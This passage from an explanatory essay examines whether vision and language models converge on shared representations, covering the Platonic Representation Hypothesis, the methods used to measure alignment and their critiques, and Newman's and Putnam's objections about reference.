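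Corrections within a conversation may also matter, even though they leave the model's settings unchanged. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, which researchers call in-context learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue tentatively that this can temporarily favour states that help with the task, and that the standard of success may lie outside language. In an experiment they mention, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave text models a few colour words paired with numbers for amounts of red, green and blue, then asked for the numbers for other words. If such temporary selection is enough to give a state a function, a user who shows an assistant several foxes and dogs, and corrects it each time, might briefly give it a state whose function is to tell them apart.

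It isn't obvious which part of the system would have that state, because modern assistants may combine a model with stored notes, search tools and other programs. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the underlying model, to the temporary state of the whole system or to a process that extends over time. The model's fixed settings are a natural candidate for the content of "dog", since they store what training selected. The content of "that dog by the gate" depends on the current frames and the conversation, so it would have to belong to something that lasts only as long as they do.

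## Similar representations in text and vision models

A vision model such as DINOv3 can learn from photographs without captions, and many language models have learned from text alone. Yet the two kinds of model tend to treat the same things as similar. If a language model's embeddings for captions about dogs are close to those for captions about foxes, a vision model's embeddings for photographs of dogs are probably close to those for photographs of foxes. Some researchers conclude that both kinds of model are learning about the same world. A sceptic can reply that agreement between two sets of numbers doesn't make either set about dogs.

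### Measuring alignment

*Representational alignment* is the degree to which two models treat the same items as similar to one another. Researchers compare these similarities because comparing the models' embeddings number by number would be pointless. One model's embedding of a dog might be a list of 768 numbers and the other's a list of 4,096, and the tenth number has a different role in each.

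Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured alignment by counting shared neighbours. They took a set of pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found the k items closest to each item in each model. If V(i) is the set of item i's neighbours in the vision model and T(i) is the set in the language model, the score for n items is

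A = (1/n) Σᵢ |V(i) ∩ T(i)| / k.

The bars mean the number of items the sets have in common. Here is an invented example with five items that each have two neighbours.

| Item | Neighbours in the vision model | Neighbours in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | fox, cat | cat, fox | 2 |
| Fox | dog, cat | dog, snake | 1 |
| Cat | fox, dog | dog, fox | 2 |
| Snake | rope, fox | fox, cat | 1 |
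| Rope | snake, cat | dog, cat | 1 |

The vision model puts the rope next to the snake because they look alike, while the language model puts it next to the dog because people write about tying up dogs. The models share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because two neighbours picked at random from the other four items would match half the model's neighbours on average, for a score of 0.5. The chance score for k neighbours among n items is k/(n − 1). For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, it is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01.

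### From linear maps to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Some of the earlier evidence came from connecting models that had already been trained. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo and colleagues connected an image network to GPT-J, a text model with six billion adjustable settings. They left both models unchanged and used captioned pictures to train one linear layer between them. Such a layer multiplies the numbers in an embedding by fixed weights and adds up the results, so it can do little more than translate between the models' representations. The combined system could still write captions. An image network trained without any language passed on visible properties such as an animal's size, but networks trained with labels or captions better conveyed which animal it was. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) describes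 a similar system with linear layers in both directions.

In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues compared the representations of language and vision models more directly, using four families of language models and three designs of vision model. They found that the language models' representations partly converged toward the same geometry as those of the vision models. How closely a word's representations matched depended on how common the word was, how many meanings it had and how varied its pictures were.

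People still have to supply matching words and pictures to fit these linear maps. Huh and colleagues compare this with William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether someone born blind who gained sight could tell a cube from a sphere just by looking. Children who gained sight after being blind from birth couldn't do so at first but learned quickly, perhaps because what they saw had much the same structure as what they already knew by touch.

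Huh and colleagues then compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it aligned with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten, though this is about sixteen times the chance score. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with a lot left to explain.

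"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because pictures and text have a common cause. Dogs, for example, affect both photographs and sentences, so it argues that a model that becomes very good at predicting either must learn the structure of the world that produced it. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave.

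They showed mathematically how this could happen in an idealised world. The *pointwise mutual information* of two things measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Suppose dogs appear in 1 per cent of scenes, leads in 1 per cent and both in 0.5 per cent. By chance, they would appear together in only 0.01 per cent. They therefore occur together 50 times as often as expected, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the log of that ratio, is about 3.9. Suppose also that each thing in the world has exactly one picture and one description, which it shares with nothing else. The counts would then be the same in pictures and text, and so would the PMI. Some kinds of contrastive training produce embeddings whose similarities match the PMI, apart from a constant. Two models trained this way separately, one on pictures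 and one on text, would therefore learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. No photograph means "I believe in the freedom of speech", and even a long description leaves out much of what a solar eclipse looks like. Huh and colleagues accept that such differences may limit how closely models can align. They tested this by varying the length of captions, and found that the models' representations of pictures and captions aligned better when the captions were more detailed.

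They also tried a simple case, colour. They counted how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and placed colours that often occurred together close to each other. They then arranged 20 colour words according to the embeddings of text models. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar people judge the colours to be.

### Corrections for size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger models can appear more aligned than they are. Larger models have longer embeddings, and some measures give longer embeddings higher scores even when the embeddings are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so two models with 40 layers each have 1,600 chances to get a high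 score.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, then calculated the highest score again. They did this many times to find a threshold, c, that shuffled data rarely exceed, and rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (score − c) / (1 − c)

The correction sets any score below the threshold to zero. After it was applied, the trend largely disappeared for measures that compare the models' similarities across the whole collection. The trend remained for measures of shared neighbours, but the distances to those neighbours didn't match across models. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only on which things they place near each other.

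*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mixes up two differences, because the measures of the whole collection also compared distances, while the measure of neighbours didn't. The paper therefore introduces a measure of the whole collection that doesn't compare distances. The measure joins all the items into one network for each model, with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' networks share. Agreement on this measure also rose with the models' ability. The trend weakened when the lengths of the shared links had to match too, and it flattened further as that requirement became stricter.

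A road map and a local resident's sketch might show the same villages as neighbours and the same roads joining them, but different mileages. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) generalises this point by ranking measures of similarity from strict to lenient. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement by the strictest measure, but the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, one of the more lenient measures.

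### Larger collections and newer models

With only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have no close match, so its nearest neighbours in both models are other vehicles. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested what happens when better matches are available. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items but searched for their neighbours among a million Wikipedia pictures, and then among 15 million from LAION. In a large collection, the two models may produce different but reasonable matches, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

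For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 in the largest collection, meaning that they shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Many of the remaining matches were near-copies of the same picture. Comparisons between two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size can't fully explain the drop.

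However, the score stayed steady when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection by always using the nearest 1 per cent. In a collection of a million, that is 10,000 neighbours, which might include pictures of cars of every make and from every angle. The models apparently agree about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues add that ten neighbours among 1,024 items is also about 1 per cent, so the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found was already broad. Koepke's team got similar results with 100,000 videos and 100,000 sound recordings.

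They also checked whether the trend continued in newer language models. They tested 55 models, including recent ones that beat the best model in the 2024 study on at least one test of ability. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing the newer models' average, with squared errors 1.58 to 2.75 times as large. The trend partly continued on two tests of predicting ordinary text, but many recent models score close to the maximum on those.

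In another test, Koepke and colleagues had a commercial model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures. Longer captions improved alignment, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They then compared the models' full lists of distances between pictures and found that vision and language models agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as well as vision models agreed with each other. On a measure that mostly reflects the broadest differences, the figure was 83 to 92 per cent.

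They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. When they compared only pictures within the same category, such as one breed of dog, agreement rose to between 77 and 85 per cent of the level for vision models. If the models disagreed only about fine detail, one would expect agreement to be lower within a category than across the whole collection.

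Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that poor captions were hiding the trend. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3, varying the source of the captions while keeping the number of pictures at 1,024 and the number of neighbours at ten. They calculated the correlation between the language models' alignment and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

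| Captions | Correlation between alignment and MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Short web pictures' captions written by a model (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Short, untidy Wikipedia captions (WIT) | 0.46 |
| Long, careful captions written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same careful captions, shortened to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

With 21 models, a correlation of 0.26 could easily be due to chance, but the two correlations for careful captions are unlikely to be. Length seems to matter less than quality, since the shortened captions did almost as well. The correlation was 0.73 for ARC, a test of science questions, but was not significant for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. This makes sense if the shared structure is mostly about ordinary things, since knowing what they look like doesn't help with arithmetic.

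Separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 on the careful captions, higher than CLIP, even though CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions. That training doesn't require its picture and text networks to agree on all the neighbours. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data scored higher still, at about 0.5. Herbst and colleagues also found that the agreement between text and pictures appears mostly in the later layers, and that about 100 dimensions capture most of it, although the language models' embeddings have between 1,536 and 5,120.

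These results conflict less with those of Koepke and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Herbst and colleagues found that the trend persists, but in small collections, where Koepke and colleagues also found agreement about broad categories. The two groups also asked different statistical questions. Better models can align better on average across old and new models together, even if the newest ones fall below a line fitted to the old ones. Both groups found that models trained on different kinds of data align much less than models trained on the same kind. It is unclear whether the trend would hold in a collection of a million pictures with careful captions.

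### Human judgements and small details

In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) used a different measure and reached a more optimistic conclusion about detail. They fitted a linear map to predict one model's embeddings from the other's, then checked how well the predictions correlated with the real embeddings of new items.

This measure also showed the strongest alignment in the middle and later layers. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees had little effect on alignment. Removing the background lowered it, and removing the objects while keeping the background lowered it further. Scrambling the words of a caption made its embedding much harder to predict from the picture. That might be because word order carries information about the scene, but a scrambled sentence's embedding may also be harder to predict from anything.

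To compare models with people, He and colleagues used 1,000 cases in which someone had requested a picture, received two generated versions and chosen one. In all eight pairs of models tested, the preferred pictures aligned better with the text of the requests. The researchers took this as evidence that the models share fine distinctions that people care about. However, the result concerns groups of pictures, and people may simply prefer clearer pictures, which could also be easier to match with text.

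The average embedding of several captions for the same photograph also aligned better with the photograph than a single caption's embedding did, and alignment kept improving up to about ten captions. One caption might mention a dog's breed and another the wet grass, so the average reflects more of the scene and depends less on each writer's wording.

Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, ran a stricter test of small details. They gave each picture a true caption, an unrelated caption and a slightly wrong one, which might give a ball the wrong colour. Four measures of alignment all separated the true captions from the unrelated ones, but scored the slightly wrong ones almost as high as the true ones. The models may still represent these details. The language model presumably represents "red" and "blue" differently, but replacing one word moves the whole caption's embedding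 so little that the scores hardly change.

So the apparent disagreement about detail comes partly from the choice of measure. A fitted map can ignore whatever the two models don't have in common, whereas a count of shared neighbours depends on everything that affects the distances.

### Four explanations for the agreement

The common-cause explanation is attractive because it explains why models with different designs and data would agree. Leads appear near dogs in both photographs and sentences because people walk dogs on leads. The colour experiment supports this explanation in a small way, since nearby pixels often show the same surface under slightly different light, and counting them involves no captions. But learning from the same world doesn't guarantee agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that two models will learn the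 same representation, apart from a rotation, if their data come from one world and their training pulls together examples of the same situations. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't do this directly. In an experiment, a text network with 109 million settings, trained under conditions closer to those in the proof, aligned with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did.

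Human choices may also explain some of the agreement. People tend to photograph the same things they write about, such as birthdays, pets and famous buildings, and to ignore the same things, such as the undersides of tables. Collections of text and photographs could therefore share a structure that reflects human interests as much as the world. The test sets add to this effect, because each item is something a person has both photographed and described. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues more generally that the models alone are unlikely to explain alignment, since embeddings also depend on the test data. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often want models that perform as people do, and may keep the designs that lead to humanlike similarities.

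One could test whether human choice of pictures matters by training a vision model only on footage from automatic cameras in streets, fields and forests. If the model aligned with language models about as well as DINOv3 does, shared human interests would be a poor explanation for the alignment. If alignment dropped sharply, the common-cause explanation would need to include the people who chose the pictures.

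The two sets of training data may also overlap. Language models learn from web pages that contain captions and descriptions of photographs, and vision models learn from photographs on similar pages. Koepke and colleagues say that we would expect agreement about broad categories from overlapping internet data. The overlap doesn't rule out a common cause, since a caption and its photograph can depend on the same dog, but it makes the agreement less surprising, because models that learn from the same web pages are not independent.

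Finally, the measures themselves produce some of the agreement, such as the part due to size that Gröger and colleagues corrected for. Their method removes agreement that would occur even if the captions were shuffled. It can't show whether the rest comes from the world, human interests or shared web pages, because shuffling breaks all three kinds of connection.

### Newman's objection

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if the world causes the agreement between the models, it doesn't follow that their states are about dogs, because alignment doesn't solve the disjunction problem. If a vision model and a language model both group foxes in the snow with dogs, they may be closely aligned whether or not that grouping is a mistake.

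Landau and Keren present the artefacts that Gröger and colleagues found as a practical example of this problem, but the two are different. A better measure could remove every accidental similarity between the models without showing what the models represent.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general difficulty in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know the structure of the physical world but little else about it. Newman replied that if structure is all we know, we know almost nothing, because any collection with enough things in it can be given any structure.

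Suppose a model has three states, A, B and C. A is close to B, and B is close to C, but A isn't close to C. We can define a relation that holds between a dog and a teapot and between the teapot and the Moon, but not between the dog and the Moon. Under that relation, the three things have the same structure as the three states. We could do the same with three other things, or with these three in a different order. So if we know only that the model's structure matches some relation in the world, all we learn is that the world contains at least three things.

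*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) replies to Newman's objection that a structural match is trivial. The objection works only if any relation counts. If the relation has to be a particular one, such as looking alike, a match is far from trivial, because defining a relation between a dog and a teapot doesn't make them look alike.

The reply is right about comparisons between models. Researchers choose the measure of closeness before they compare neighbours, and unrelated models score about 0.01, so a score of 0.3 is a real discovery. The reply is less helpful about reference, because something more than the structure has to determine that closeness between a model's states stands for looking alike, and not for R or some other relation.

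### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that even settling which sentences are true wouldn't settle what their words refer to. For example, he reinterpreted a sentence about a cat on a mat so that "cat" referred to cherries and "mat" to trees. A world with just two animals can illustrate this. Rex barks, Tom doesn't, and Rex chases Tom.

Suppose "Rex" refers to Tom and "Tom" refers to Rex. To make up for this, suppose also that "barks" applies to an animal if the other animal barks, and that "chases" applies to a pair of animals if the second chases the first.

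| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex barks" | Rex barks (true) | Tom is an animal whose companion barks (true) |
| "Tom barks" | Tom barks (false) | Rex is an animal whose companion barks (false) |
| "Rex chases Tom" | Rex chases Tom (true) | Tom's companion chases Rex's companion (true) |

Every sentence keeps its truth value, although both names now refer to something else. The same method works for any number of things and words. So even if a language model got every sentence right, that would not settle whether "Rex" refers to the dog or the cat.

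Adding a perfectly aligned vision model doesn't determine what a text model's states represent. Even if the alignment score were 1, we could reinterpret the states of both models in the same way without changing the score, because it depends only on which states are near each other.

The natural response is that Rex's owners used the name "Rex" when the dog was in front of them, so the name's causal history rules out the swap. Putnam anticipated this and said that a causal theory of reference is just more words, and that one could reinterpret the word "causes" too. Philosophers such as Michael Devitt and David Lewis replied that this misses the point of the theory, which claims that causes themselves, rather than our sentences about them, fix what "Rex" refers to. The dog's part in the history of the name stays the same however anyone reinterprets the word "causes".

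### Structure joined to causal history

If causes help fix reference, structure may help too. Suppose we find an unlabelled map of an island with seven dots for villages. Its shape might roughly fit several islands, and with a strange enough way of measuring distance it would fit all of them. If we learn that a surveyor drew it while walking around Skye, we know which island it shows. We can then use the arrangement of the dots to work out which one is Portree, even if we know nothing about how the surveyor drew that dot.

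A model's history might similarly connect its states with the things people have photographed and written about, while the similarities among those states help determine which state goes with which thing. A weak causal link could then contribute more to reference than it could alone. Alignment between models would be relevant to reference but not sufficient for it. If a language model's state for "dog" has the same neighbours as a vision model's state for dog pictures, and both states have dogs in their causal history, that is some evidence that both carry information about dogs.

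Even then, the similarity isn't conclusive. On the account that Coelho Mollo and Millière defend, training must also have kept the state because it carried that information, and two states can be similar for other reasons. Landau and Keren similarly recommend asking how a model uses a state when it performs a task, instead of comparing models in the abstract.

*A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* also objects to building systems that map words to pictures, because the usual methods cause "semantic contamination". This presumably means that the examples used to build the map bring in people's knowledge of which word goes with which picture. Some researchers have since matched words with pictures without paired examples, using only the similarities within each representation space. Koepke and colleagues point out that these successes come from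 small collections with tidy categories. Where the method works, it answers the worry about paired examples, but it still matches representations with other representations.

### Evidence for both sides

People who think images are only more data can cite this finding in support. If text alone gives a model much of the structure that pictures would give it, pictures add less that is new. Huh and colleagues suggest that a language model may achieve some grounding in the visual world without any pictures, and that the main advantage of training on both could be that the model needs fewer examples. A sceptic about reference can also use the finding, by arguing that the octopus on the telegraph cable might notice similar patterns in the signals for words and the signals for pictures and still have no connection to coconuts.

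Their opponents can answer that the similarity needs an explanation. If coconuts shaped both sets of signals, then the octopus's signals depend on coconuts and not only on other signals, even if the octopus never learns this. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a model's data are cut off from the world. But it applies equally to text, so it doesn't show that pictures supply a connection that text lacked.

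The remaining differences between text and vision models better support the view that pictures matter. Vision models represent details such as the pose of a car in similar ways, while language models trained on captions organise those details differently or leave them out. A model trained on both images and text could learn them. That might greatly improve what it can do with a photograph, but it needn't change what its words refer to. If Putnam had learned to tell elms from beeches, his word "elm" would still have referred to the same trees.
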